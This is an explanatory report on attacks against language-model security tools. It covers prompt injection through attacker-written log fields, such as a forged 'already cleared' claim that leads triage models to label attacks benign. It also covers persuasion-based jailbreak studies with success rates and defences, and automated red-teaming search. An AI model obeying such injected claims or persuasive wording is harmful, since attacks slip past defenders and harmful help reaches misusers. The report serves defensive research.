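# Persuasive prompts and automated jailbreak discovery against language-model security tools

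## Language-model security tools and the ways they can be attacked

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers train it first on a very large body of writing, then on examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Security companies now build these models into the tools organisations use to defend their computers. The models sort alerts, describe suspicious files, look for flaws in code and answer questions from security staff. A language model that does this work is called a security assistant.

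Two groups have reason to manipulate a language-model security tool. Some users want help that its developer wants it to withhold, such as working attack code. Some outsiders, whose emails, files and network traffic the tool examines, want it to find nothing wrong. Either group can sometimes manipulate the tool through wording alone, without breaking into the machine that runs the model, and programs can now search for wording that works.

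### How a model reads instructions and data

A model inside a product receives text from at least three sources. The operator, the company or team that runs the product, writes standing instructions called the system prompt. The user types a request. The product then fetches outside material for the model to work on, such as a web page, a log or a file. Software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and marks each stretch with its role: system, user, tool output, or the model's own earlier writing. The roles differ in authority. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the system prompt outranks the user, and the model may use tool output as information but should never follow instructions in it.

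The markers do less than they appear to, as a comparison with databases shows. SQL is the language in which programs query a database. In an SQL injection attack, someone types SQL into a search box, for example, and a poorly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the visitor's text separately from the command, so the database engine cannot run that text as a command, whatever it contains. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models have no such separation. The model only predicts the next token, and everything in the sequence affects that prediction, wherever it came from.

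Ordinary language models lack a boundary between instructions and data even at their first step, which turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A word gets the same embedding whether it appears in an operator's instruction or in a document under analysis. *ASIDE* (2025) therefore proposes giving instructions and data different embeddings. Markers and written warnings help in practice, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes them as good engineering that falls short of a hard security boundary.

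Ye and colleagues measured how much the markers affect a model's internal representation of roles. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal state. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier's output depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the markers. It assigned the model's reasoning to the reasoning role with an average probability of 85% when the markers were intact and 83% when they were all removed. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in the user's markers, the probability was 85% for the reasoning role and 2% for the user role.

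A classifier of this kind shows what a researcher can read from a model's internal state, which isn't quite the same as what drives the output. But its measure of role confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through planted text, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

In refusal training, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with answers that decline, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until declining becomes the more probable reply. Many products also add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's input and output. Refusal training and filters are both safeguards, meaning measures intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. Refusal training makes the model tend to decline harmful requests, but it doesn't give the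 model a list of forbidden acts to look up. The model may therefore answer a harmful request phrased in unfamiliar words or refuse a harmless text that resembles the training examples, and attackers can use both errors.

### One alert, from log entry to decision

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. It works from alerts from laptops, servers, network sensors, firewalls, cloud services and application logs. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts a team's load at thousands of alerts a day, with one to five minutes for each. Two thousand alerts at three minutes each would take a hundred hours of work a day. Many alerts are false alarms, real attacks get lost among them, and many teams leave a substantial share unexamined. The team's first job is triage, which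 means deciding which alerts to investigate, often by labelling each one's risk from low to critical, and recording the reasons so that an auditor can check them. Language models are attractive for triage because they can produce a label and a paragraph of reasons in seconds.

An attacker might request a page from a company's public web server and put a fragment of SQL in the page address to see whether the site will run it. The server would log the time, the sender's network address, the page requested, the browser name and perhaps a username. The attacker would have written much of that log entry. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists page addresses, browser names, request bodies and attempted usernames among the fields an attacker can fill with any text. A browser name in a log, for example, is only what the visitor's software claims to be. For these fields, the log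 is accurate only as a record of what the attacker wrote.

The company's central log system matches the SQL fragment against a detection rule and raises an alert. The security assistant picks up the alert, gathers related records, and places them in the model's input after the operator's instructions. The model returns its verdict as a label with a short summary of the evidence.

The next step depends on the product. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Security Alert Triage Agent starts automatically when a relevant alert appears. It resolves alerts that it classifies as false positives. If it classifies an alert as malicious, the incident stays open for an analyst. In both cases the agent attaches an explanation, and an analyst who disagrees can change the classification.

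An analyst is much more likely to look at open alerts than resolved ones. If the agent labels a harmless event malicious, someone spends a few minutes correcting the mistake. But an attack labeled harmless leaves the queue, and the mistake is corrected only if someone goes back to read the resolved alert.

Other vendors let the customer decide when a human reviews the agents' actions. Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026) describes AlertZero, a set of agents that the security company Elastic released as a technical preview in November 2026. An agent proposes an action, such as closing a false positive or cutting a computer off from the network, and submits its evidence. In manual mode, no action runs until an analyst approves it. In assisted mode, the agents may investigate gaps in the detection rules on their own, but an analyst must still approve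 any change. In supervised mode, the agents carry out selected actions first and analysts review the results later. An action that an analyst approves runs with the analyst's privileges and is recorded as the analyst's decision, so it matters a good deal whether the analyst read the raw log or only the model's account of it.

### The kinds of security assistant

Alert triage is probably the most visible current use of language-model security tools. *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) announced the general release of Perception, a platform of agents that test, investigate and repair a customer's systems. Microsoft says its triage agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue of Defender, its security suite. A second agent takes the confirmed threats, reconstructs what the intruder did and recommends a response. Customers can set both agents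 to start before an analyst opens the alert. Because the second agent investigates only confirmed threats, it never examines a real attack that the triage agent has dismissed.

Microsoft's triage agent began as a phishing detection tool for emails that employees had reported as suspicious, and the company extended it to identity and cloud alerts in 2026. In an announcement for that year's RSA security conference, Microsoft (2026) claimed that the phishing agent identifies 6.5 times as many malicious alerts as human analysts working alone. In a separate announcement, Microsoft (2026) reported that the agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network, an American hospital group, more than 200 hours a month. Both figures come from the vendor and are weak evidence of how well the agent handles emails written to deceive it.

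In malware analysis, the model reads a suspicious program, or code that other tools have recovered from it, and explains what the program does. VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service, has offered such explanations since 2023 through its Code Insight feature. In code review, the model looks for flaws in the customer's own software. OpenAI's Aardvark, announced in October 2025, checks a code repository and programmers' changes to it for vulnerabilities.

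The rise in published vulnerabilities helps explain the demand for that kind of help. Microsoft counted more than 96,000 in 2026, compared with roughly 40,000 in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026). The article describes Perception as Microsoft's answer to OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Mythos.

Security assistants also advise analysts in a chat window. An analyst might ask what an unfamiliar command does, or ask the assistant to translate a detection rule from one vendor's format to another's. Elastic's new release, for example, lets analysts edit translated rules in chat.

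Vendors of these tools mostly offer the same reassurance, that a person approves the important steps. CrowdStrike (2026), another large security company, says that its agents pause before using a sensitive tool and wait for an analyst to approve or reject. This is a useful guard against drastic actions, but an intruder's easiest win is an agent that does nothing. Closing an alert looks routine, and whether it needs approval depends on the product and how the customer has configured it.

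### Jailbreaks, injected text and ordinary evasion

A jailbreak induces a language model to "ignore, circumvent, or override" its safety behaviour or guardrails, so that it produces output its makers intend it to withhold. This definition comes from *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. People also use the word more loosely, for any trick played on a language model.

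The entry lists strategies that people use by hand, such as role-play, fictional framing and slow escalation over several turns, and algorithms that automate those strategies or search directly for effective strings of tokens. It also includes altering a model's weights to remove its refusals, which makes persuasive prompts unnecessary. For a security assistant that a company rents from a vendor, the relevant jailbreak is a prompt or a conversation, and the attacker is the user.

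In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in material that the model will read later, and the model treats the text as an instruction or as trusted context. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The attack can work even though the recruiter asked for nothing improper and the candidate never used the system. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf. He adds that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is inherently confusable, so operators should plan for the risk that remains.

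Ordinary evasion, which removes or disguises evidence, is much older than attacks specific to language models. An intruder rewrites malware so that it matches no known signature, or spreads password guesses over a week and a hundred addresses to stay below alert thresholds. Zhao and colleagues describe this weakness when they call rule-based systems brittle against unseen variants. Evasion can also work against a statistical detector, a language model or a tired analyst.

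One way to tell injection from evasion is to ask whether the attack would also fool a detector that matches patterns and understands no English. It is evasion if it would, and injection if it works only on a system that understands prose. A single file can contain both.

### A log field that claims authority

Suppose the sender of the SQL probe poses as the security team's administrator by adding a few words to his browser name, saying that the team has already cleared this entry. Pandey and Bhujang call this trick a persona hijack, and it was the most effective they tried for getting a model to label malicious logs benign.

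When an attacker puts an appeal to authority in text that an analyst asks a model to summarize, the attack has a lot in common with a jailbreak. It works entirely through persuasion, and appeals to authority are a standard technique for talking a model out of a refusal. But the attacker has no account and has never talked to the model, and the user is an analyst who asked for the summary in good faith.

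The attack also does not defeat a safeguard in the usual sense, although one could stretch MITRE's wording to cover it, since the operator surely intends the model not to label attacks harmless. A triage tool has to be free to answer "harmless", perhaps thousands of times a day, and refusal training does not prevent that answer. More refusal training would therefore not help.

The case also differs from ordinary evasion, because the complete SQL fragment is still in the log and the detection rule has already matched it. Pandey and Bhujang likewise say of their results that the model did not miss the attack's signature, but that the forged authority changed the significance the model gave it. The case therefore belongs under indirect prompt injection, as an injection that uses a jailbreak technique.

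The added words need not give an order. "The team has cleared this entry" is a factual claim, and a model that had learned never to obey text inside data could still accept it as true. Such claims are sometimes true, because companies hire testers to probe their own systems, and some scanners identify themselves in the browser name. A good analyst checks the company's own records to find out whether a test was under way, rather than taking the visitor's word for it. The definition of indirect prompt injection therefore has to mention trusted context as well as instructions, and a clean separation of instructions from data, if anyone achieved it, would solve only part of the problem.

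### What attackers want and what they can see

A jailbreak aims to get harmful help from the assistant against its developer's intention, such as attack code, a phishing email, or an explanation of how to get past a defence. The attacker is the user, who may be a customer, an employee with a grudge, or somebody with a stolen login. Because the attacker sees everything the model sends back, they can read a refusal, change their wording and try again, and a program can do this for them much faster. Harmful requests are also harder to separate from acceptable ones here than in a general chatbot, because a security assistant must be able to discuss malware to be useful to its customers.

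A false benign verdict is the assistant's judgement that malicious material is harmless. Here the attacker is the author of the material. Pandey and Bhujang assume he can send traffic to a public server but has no credentials, no access to the internal network, and no way to change the log once the system has stored it. He knows that a language model will read the logs, but not what its instructions are. He never sees the verdict and can only watch from outside for signs of it, such as a stolen password that still works the next morning. Those signs are slow and ambiguous, since the password may still work only because nobody has got to the alert yet.

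However, the attacker can practise elsewhere by buying the same product or running a similar model at home. He can refine his text there, where he sees all the answers, and then use it once on the real target. How much this helps depends on transfer, which is how well an attack developed on one model works on another.

The remaining failure is an induced refusal, which exploits the model's own safeguards. An attacker puts text in a malicious file that triggers the model's refusal training, and the assistant declines to analyse the file. Again, the attacker is an outsider who sees no output. The attack succeeds once the model refuses, even if it never calls the file harmless.

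The damage then depends on how a pipeline that expects one of four risk labels handles a reply containing none of them. If it passes the file to a human, the attacker has caused some delay. If it records that the model reported no threat, the effect is the same as a false benign verdict. A developer who makes a model quicker to refuse, in order to prevent harmful help, may also make it easier for malware writers to trigger a refusal, and no setting removes this conflict entirely.

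### The basic measure

Researchers report the strength of all these attacks as an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack succeeded under stated rules:

attack success rate = number of test requests on which the attack succeeded ÷ number of test requests

For an attack through data, the "request" is the item that the model has to judge. Pandey and Bhujang gave their model 200 synthetic logs in each condition, but the success rate covers only the 120 that were malicious and carried the injected text. When that text made a false claim of authority and the model had no defence beyond a bare prompt, it labelled about 82 of the 120 benign, or 68%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly ±8 percentage points.

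The 68% comes from gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so it illustrates the arithmetic but is not a guide to current products. The rules for scoring and for the number of tries matter as much as the division. A label is easy to score, but a free-text summary needs a judge to decide whether it understates the attack. An attack allowed a hundred tries at each request will have a higher success rate than the same attack allowed one.

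## Persuading a language model to comply

A persuasive prompt is a request reworded with a technique that influences people, such as an appeal to authority. The attacker hopes the model will comply where it would refuse the plain version. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) describes persuasion as a process that changes another person's "beliefs, attitudes, or behaviors". Researchers can observe only the behaviour of a language model, so saying that someone persuaded it means, at least, that it complied more often with the technique than without it.

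### How persuasive prompts differ from other jailbreaks

A persuasive prompt reads like a message from someone with a reason for asking, and it doesn't need the odd features that many other jailbreaks depend on. In role-play, the attacker tells the model to act as a character, or sets the request inside a novel or an imaginary scene. Other attackers disguise the request by putting it into a cipher or a language that is rare in the model's training data. Others add a string of characters that is meaningless to human readers, which they find with a program that searches for whatever makes a compliant answer more probable.

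Some filters block highly improbable text, which works against meaningless strings. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, left such filters out of their tests because persuasive prompts are fluent and score as normal text. Persuasion is harder to separate from role-play, since a user who falsely claims to be a forensic scientist is also playing a part. Still, a later taxonomy of jailbreaks, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), classifies persuasion as a separate family.

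Zeng and colleagues illustrate their techniques with a request to quit smoking. In a logical appeal, the speaker lists the diseases that smoking causes and the damage that quitting would reverse, and asks the smoker to draw the conclusion. Other techniques support the same request in different ways, some of which give the smoker no information about smoking. Someone using authority might quote a lung specialist, and someone using social proof might mention that most of the smoker's colleagues have already stopped. The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a request small enough to accept, such as one morning without a cigarette, and moves on to a week once the smoker has agreed. A speaker using time pressure might add that a free course on quitting closes on Friday.

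The psychologist Robert Cialdini grouped techniques like these under a few principles. His earlier list, as *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare* gives it, has six:

- authority: people defer to experts
- commitment: they try to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to
- liking: they help those they like
- reciprocity: they return favours
- scarcity: they value what is running out
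- social proof: they copy what others do

A seventh principle, unity, came later and covers favouritism towards one's own group. *Applying persuasive messages to reduce public outdoor smoking* uses the principles to try to move smokers away from the doors of public buildings. Researchers have also used the principles to explain social engineering, in which an attacker talks an employee into giving up a password or holding a door open. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* reviews several attempts to adapt the list to that purpose. Security staff have therefore known for years that attackers use these techniques on people.

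### Zeng and colleagues' scan of 40 techniques

Zeng and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing. In their January 2024 preprint, they group the techniques into 13 strategies, but the table lists 15, as does the conference version from that August. They class nine as unethical, including threats, rumours and misrepresentation.

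The researchers then needed a way to apply each technique to many harmful requests. GPT-4 was unreliable at rewording them because it sometimes softened a request or turned it into a different one. So they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on 120 rewordings of one harmful question, three for each technique. That was enough for the model to reword questions on unrelated subjects.

The first experiment also targeted GPT-3.5. At the time, OpenAI's usage policy listed 14 categories of forbidden use, including malware and fraud. The scan took three requests in each category and reworded each one 20 times with each of 40 techniques, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

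GPT-3.5 blocked all the plain requests, but some reworded requests succeeded in every category. Prompts using logical appeal or an authority's endorsement succeeded more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats worked comparatively poorly. Requests about fraud and illegal activity succeeded most often, and requests for hateful or violent content were refused more often. How well a technique worked also depended on the subject. Logical appeal worked well for unlicensed legal advice and less well for political campaigning, while negative emotional appeals showed the opposite pattern. A filter that blocked only the few techniques with the highest average success would therefore miss many successful prompts.

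For the second experiment, Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewording model on 230 prompts that had already succeeded, then attacked five models with 50 harmful requests from a standard test set. They tried the techniques one at a time on each request, each in a fresh conversation, until one succeeded according to the judge. One pass through all 40 techniques counted as a single trial.

| Target model | Success within 3 passes | Success within 10 passes |
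|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | no figure given |
| Claude 2 | 0% | no figure given |

Ten passes allow up to 400 prompts per request. If each prompt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 400 prompts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, but the calculation shows how much repeated attempts can raise the success rate. The result therefore suggests that a persistent automated user could nearly always find a wording that worked, which is a weaker claim than that a single persuasive prompt works 92% of the time.

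Zeng and colleagues also argue that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand the appeal better. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4 had complied with one more of the 50 requests than GPT-3.5 after three passes, and with one fewer after ten. The 0% success rate on the two Claude models counts against the claim, and no other attack in the same comparison exceeded 4% on either of them. The researchers suggest that Anthropic's use of feedback from AI systems in training may explain this, but they did not test it. They also note that Claude models of the period were vulnerable to elaborate fictional scenarios, so resisting persuasion did not make them robust in general.

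All five targets date from 2023, so the figures are out of date. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (Ke, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reported a 90% success rate on GPT-4 with repeated rewording, but it counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

### What the early defences did

Zeng and colleagues tested seven existing defences against the prompts from the ten-pass attack. The most effective defence on GPT-4 was to have another model rephrase the prompt first, which cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 60%. The same step cut the rate on Llama 2 from 92% to 34%. Defences that randomly dropped, inserted or swapped characters left the rate on GPT-4 at 80% or more. Those defences suit attacks that depend on an exact string, but a persuasive paragraph still makes sense with typing errors.

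The preprint also tests two defences designed for persuasion. Zeng and colleagues first added a sentence to the system prompt stating that the model was not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong. This lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 92% to 38%, while the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of ten, fell only slightly, from 8.97 to 8.85. They also fine-tuned a model to reduce every prompt to its core question before the target received it. This lowered the success rate to 2%, but the MT-Bench score fell to 6.65, presumably because the summariser also removes details that honest users need.

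The 2% is a best case for the defender, because the summariser and the attacker were trained on examples from the same pool of prompts, and nobody revised the attack once the defence was in place.

Both defences also worked against attacks that use meaningless strings. Adding the sentence to the system prompt cut the success rate of one such attack on GPT-3.5 from 86% to zero. Zeng and colleagues take this as a hint that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion. A simpler explanation doesn't require the string to persuade the model of anything. A summariser drops a meaningless string because it is not part of the question, and a reminder about right and wrong may make a model more likely to refuse anything suspicious.

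### The 2025 pilot

A test of persuasion has to compare two prompts that differ only in the persuasion. Zeng and colleagues compared plain requests with reworded ones, and the rewording also changed the length, the vocabulary and the stated purpose. Meincke and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, with Cialdini among the authors, wrote a matched control for every persuasive prompt. The quantity of interest is then the lift:

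lift = compliance rate with the principle − compliance rate with the matched control

In a 2025 pilot, Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini two requests, to call the user a jerk and to explain how to make a regulated drug. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control. In the authority pair, the user says someone assured them that the model would help. In the control, that person is Jim Smith, who knows nothing about AI, and in the persuasive version it is Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer. Across 28,000 conversations, 1,000 for each version of each prompt, compliance rose from 33.3% with the controls to 72.0% with the persuasive prompts.

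| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, with principle | Drug, control | Drug, with principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

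The control prompts are meant to omit the persuasion principle being tested, yet compliance with the same drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across them, depending on the surrounding wording. The bare question scored 0.7%. In the prompt that scored 99.9%, the user remarked that humans are impressive compared with other animals, asked for a favour and announced a chemistry question. Flattery of the model can't explain the increase, because the prompt didn't flatter it. GPT-4o mini was evidently very sensitive to wording of all kinds, and in some rows of the table the control wording alone accounted for most of the compliance.

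When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more compounds, persuasion still raised compliance by 28 percentage points. The effect was smaller in a follow-up on the larger GPT-4o. In 12 of the 49 combinations of principle and request, the model complied with every control prompt, and in ten it never complied, with or without persuasion. In the remaining 27, compliance rose from 23% to 33%.

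### The 2026 study

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) published the full study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2026. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 mini from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, each a small, fast member of its model family.

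Every request asked for help in making a regulated substance. The researchers grouped candidates from US government lists by type, measured how often models complied with a request for each, and chose six that models neither always refused nor always helped with, so that persuasion could either raise or lower compliance. This selection partly determines the control rate, and the experiment does not cover requests that models refuse every time.

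The experiment tested three models with six substances, seven principles and two versions of each prompt. It ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations, or 126,000 in total. A language model graded the answers as no, partial or full compliance, where a partial answer withheld details that someone would need to carry out the procedure. Its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, the headline rates count compliance "in some capacity", so they include partial answers.

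Compliance rose from 35.3% in the control conversations to 51.3% in the persuasive ones. The table shows the pooled results for each principle and how the paired prompts differ in the published examples.

| Principle | Control version | Persuasive version | Control rate | Persuasive rate | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A stranger asks | A famous scientist asks | 25% | 35% | 10 |
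| Commitment | The question alone | The question after the model has answered an easier, related one | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | A mention of earlier discussions | Praise for the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user photographed some notes for the model | The user wrote the notes out by hand | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | A request in a technical format | The same, with a sign that the system will soon restart | 54% | 63% | 9 |
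| Social proof | University courses discuss the topic | The same, and students commonly look into it | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A stranger asks | A sister asks | 23% | 45% | 22 |

The lift was positive in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and statistically significant in 19. Commitment raises the average considerably, and the other six principles have a mean lift of about 12 points. The lift can be much larger for a single combination. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that for one substance, changing the stranger to a sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%.

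Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the principles, because the effects varied substantially with the wording of each principle. With 9,000 conversations on each side, the rates are accurate to about one percentage point for the wordings used, but they cover only one pair of wordings per principle. Handwriting some notes is a small favour, for example, and a bigger one might have scored higher. The order also changes from model to model, as *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) likewise reports.

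The lift of 16 points is less than half the pilot's 39. Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference to the pilot's smaller model, which did not reason before answering, and to its easier request, the insult. The insult can't explain much of the difference, because the pilot's lift was nearly the same for the insult request (39 points) and the drug request (38). GPT-4o mini also complied with the insult request less often than with the drug request in the control condition. The newer models may well be harder to persuade, but the prompts, scoring and choice of requests also changed, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much harder.

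### Two explanations

Meincke and colleagues say that nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on language models, but they offer the explanation they find most plausible. Models learn from human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours and go easier on their own relatives. A model trained to predict such text learns that certain social cues tend to come before agreement, so a prompt containing one of those cues makes words of agreement more probable. Developers then train the model on feedback from people, who tend to prefer polite and cooperative answers, and this may teach it to give way under social pressure as people do. The researchers call such behaviour "parahuman" because it resembles human behaviour, but the term does not imply that the model has human experience.

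Zeng and colleagues had made a similar suggestion about training text, noting that the word "persuasion" appears more than 1.5 million times in C4, a large collection of web pages used to train models. This is weak support, since people rarely use the word while persuading someone. Neither group tested its suggestion directly by comparing models before and after training on human feedback, or models trained on different kinds of text.

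The rival explanation is that the wording changes the apparent context or legitimacy of the request. The right answer often depends on who is asking and why, and a model usually has no evidence of either except the text it is given. A security assistant should explain malware to an analyst investigating an infection, but should not help someone who plans to spread it. If a prompt makes a request look like coursework or professional research, the model may treat it as lower risk. On this view, the model responds to the attacker's false evidence much as it would to true evidence. The claim in a log field that the security team had already cleared an entry could work the same way.

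The two explanations overlap because authority is partly a reason to believe that a request is proper. They differ when a cue has no bearing on whether the request is proper. For example, a compliment or a countdown gives the model no reason to think a dangerous request is safer.

Zeng and colleagues' results cannot show whether models comply because of the persuasion or because the request seems legitimate. Several of their published examples, listed under different persuasion techniques, add that the user wants the answer for academic study or public safety. One also asks for a high-level description instead of the instructions originally requested, so the model is answering a milder question.

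### What the matched controls isolate

The 2026 controls are much better, though they differ in how well they isolate the principle. Reciprocity has one of the most closely matched pairs, since the user supplies the same notes in both versions and only the effort of preparing them differs. The liking pair is also fairly well matched, with a compliment in one version and a neutral remark of similar length in the other. In the scarcity pair, the persuasive version adds a few technical fields about a restart, which have no obvious bearing on whether the request is acceptable. These three principles have the smallest lifts, at 7 to 9 points, and provide the best evidence that social cues have an effect by themselves.

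Both versions of the authority pair mention the stranger and the scientist, and only the speaker changes, which controls for the mere mention of a famous name. But a chemist who asks about chemistry is also a more credible questioner than an unknown person, so the pair does not rule out legitimacy as an explanation. Social proof has the same difficulty, because a statement that students commonly study a problem both describes what other people do and makes the question sound like a routine exercise.

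In the unity pair, a question from someone the model's character has never seen before may sound suspicious, which could lower compliance. The 22-point lift would then combine an increase due to the sister with a decrease due to the stranger. A third version that doesn't specify who is asking would separate the two effects. These prompts also set up a small scene and cast the model as a chemistry student, which is role-play by the usual definition. Both versions share the scene, so it cannot produce the lift, but it may well affect both compliance rates.

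Commitment raises compliance the most, but its control is the least closely matched. In the persuasive version, the model has already answered a related, easier question, while the control has no earlier exchange. Consistency with that earlier answer might explain why the model then answers the harder question. But the earlier exchange also establishes chemistry as the topic and puts a full, compliant answer into the text that the model is continuing. A next-word predictor could continue in the same manner without anything like commitment.

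The reciprocity prompts offer a partial check, because they also contain related chemical information, supplied by the user, and their control rate was only 24%. Related material in the conversation is apparently not enough to produce a rate of 83%, though the two prompts differ in other ways too. The higher rate seems to depend on the model having written the earlier answer itself. A better control would include an earlier exchange of the same length in which the model helped with something unrelated. Whatever the mechanism, the result matters to anyone defending a chat assistant, because real conversations have earlier turns. *PsychJail* (2026), for example, describes an attack that learns persuasion over several turns.

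The controls also leave open whether a persuasive prompt helps an attacker at all. In the published example, the commitment control is just the question, with no scene, stranger or compliment added. If the other commitment controls followed the same pattern, the three models complied with the bare question 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive prompts based on authority (35%), liking (26%), reciprocity (31%) and, by a small margin, unity (45%).

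This is because the surrounding material had lowered compliance before the principle raised it. Averaged over all seven principles, the persuasive prompts beat the bare question by only about four points. The lift still measures the effect of a social cue, which the researchers set out to study, but the small gain over the bare question counts against their conclusion that familiar tactics such as fabricated authority make it easy for a malicious user to get a model to comply. However, an attacker can choose the best wording, and commitment, social proof and scarcity all did better than the bare question.

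The evidence supports persuasion in a limited sense. Some cues that carry no information about a request's legitimacy raised compliance by several points in models from three companies. The larger increases came from wordings that also changed the conversation's history or made the request seem more normal, so the experiment does not show how much of those increases the persuasion principle caused.

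### When the model names the tactic

Meincke and colleagues report that the models sometimes identified the persuasion during testing, but they do not say how often. In the liking condition, one model wrote in its reasoning, "The user is trying to butter me up".

A sentence like that shows that the model can classify the wording as a tactic, but not that doing so protects the model. Written reasoning also may not reveal what determined the answer, since a model can describe a compliment as manipulation and then comply anyway.

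Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a persuasion tactic often backfires when a model spots it, causing compliance rates to "plummet". They gave no figures for the drop, so it is hard to judge how strong this protection is. With newer models, they had to make the time pressure less conspicuous by placing it among routine technical details. They had therefore revised at least some of the prompts behind the 51.3% figure in response to the models' behaviour, and cruder versions would presumably have done worse.

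Both explanations can account for persuasion that backfires. People resist persuasion once they notice it, and a model could have learned that pattern from human text. Obvious flattery attached to a dangerous request is also evidence that the user has bad intentions, so a model that weighs whether a request is legitimate should become more cautious.

In the interview, Meincke and Shapiro also said that telling a model about a survey of people makes it more likely to comply, while a survey of AIs has no effect. That would fit the idea that models absorb human deference to other humans, but it is hard to reconcile with the pilot. The pilot's social-proof prompt for the insult cited the behaviour of other language models, and compliance rose from 90% to 96% when the claimed share of models that complied went from 8% to 92%. The effect is small, however, and GPT-4o mini is an older model.

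Meincke and colleagues conclude that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning, because persuasion still worked with reasoning switched on. But reasoning was on in every conversation, so their experiment cannot show whether it reduces the effect, increases it or makes no difference. Running the same prompts on the same models with reasoning off would answer that. To test whether naming the persuasion tactic helps a model resist it, researchers could add or delete the sentence in which the model names the tactic, then let the model finish its answer from there. Comparing conversations with and without such a sentence would mislead, because a model may be more likely to write it when it is already likely to refuse.

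## Automated search for jailbreaks

Zeng and colleagues did a simple kind of search when they tried 40 persuasion techniques, because the target's answers had no effect on what they tried next. Newer programs use each answer to choose the next attempt. Developers and security teams run such programs to find weaknesses before an attacker does, a practice they call automated red-teaming.

### The search problem

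The attacker has a harmful goal and wants a prompt that makes the target model, the model under attack, carry it out. A judge, usually another language model, scores the answer. The problem is then:

find the prompt p that maximises J(g, T(p)), using at most B queries

Here g is the goal, T(p) is the target's answer to the prompt, J is the judge's score, and B is the budget of attempts per goal. Trying every prompt is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different strings of just 20 tokens.

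Search programs work in a loop. An attacker, which can be a language model or a simpler program, proposes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker uses the score, and often the answer itself, to revise the prompt. The loop ends when an answer scores high enough or the budget runs out. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) treats this arrangement of attacker, target and judge as the field's common framework, with variety as an aim alongside a high success rate. Defenders need variety because a hundred versions of one trick expose only one weakness. The search will also exploit the judge's mistakes, since a harmless answer misjudged as harmful scores as well as a harmful one.

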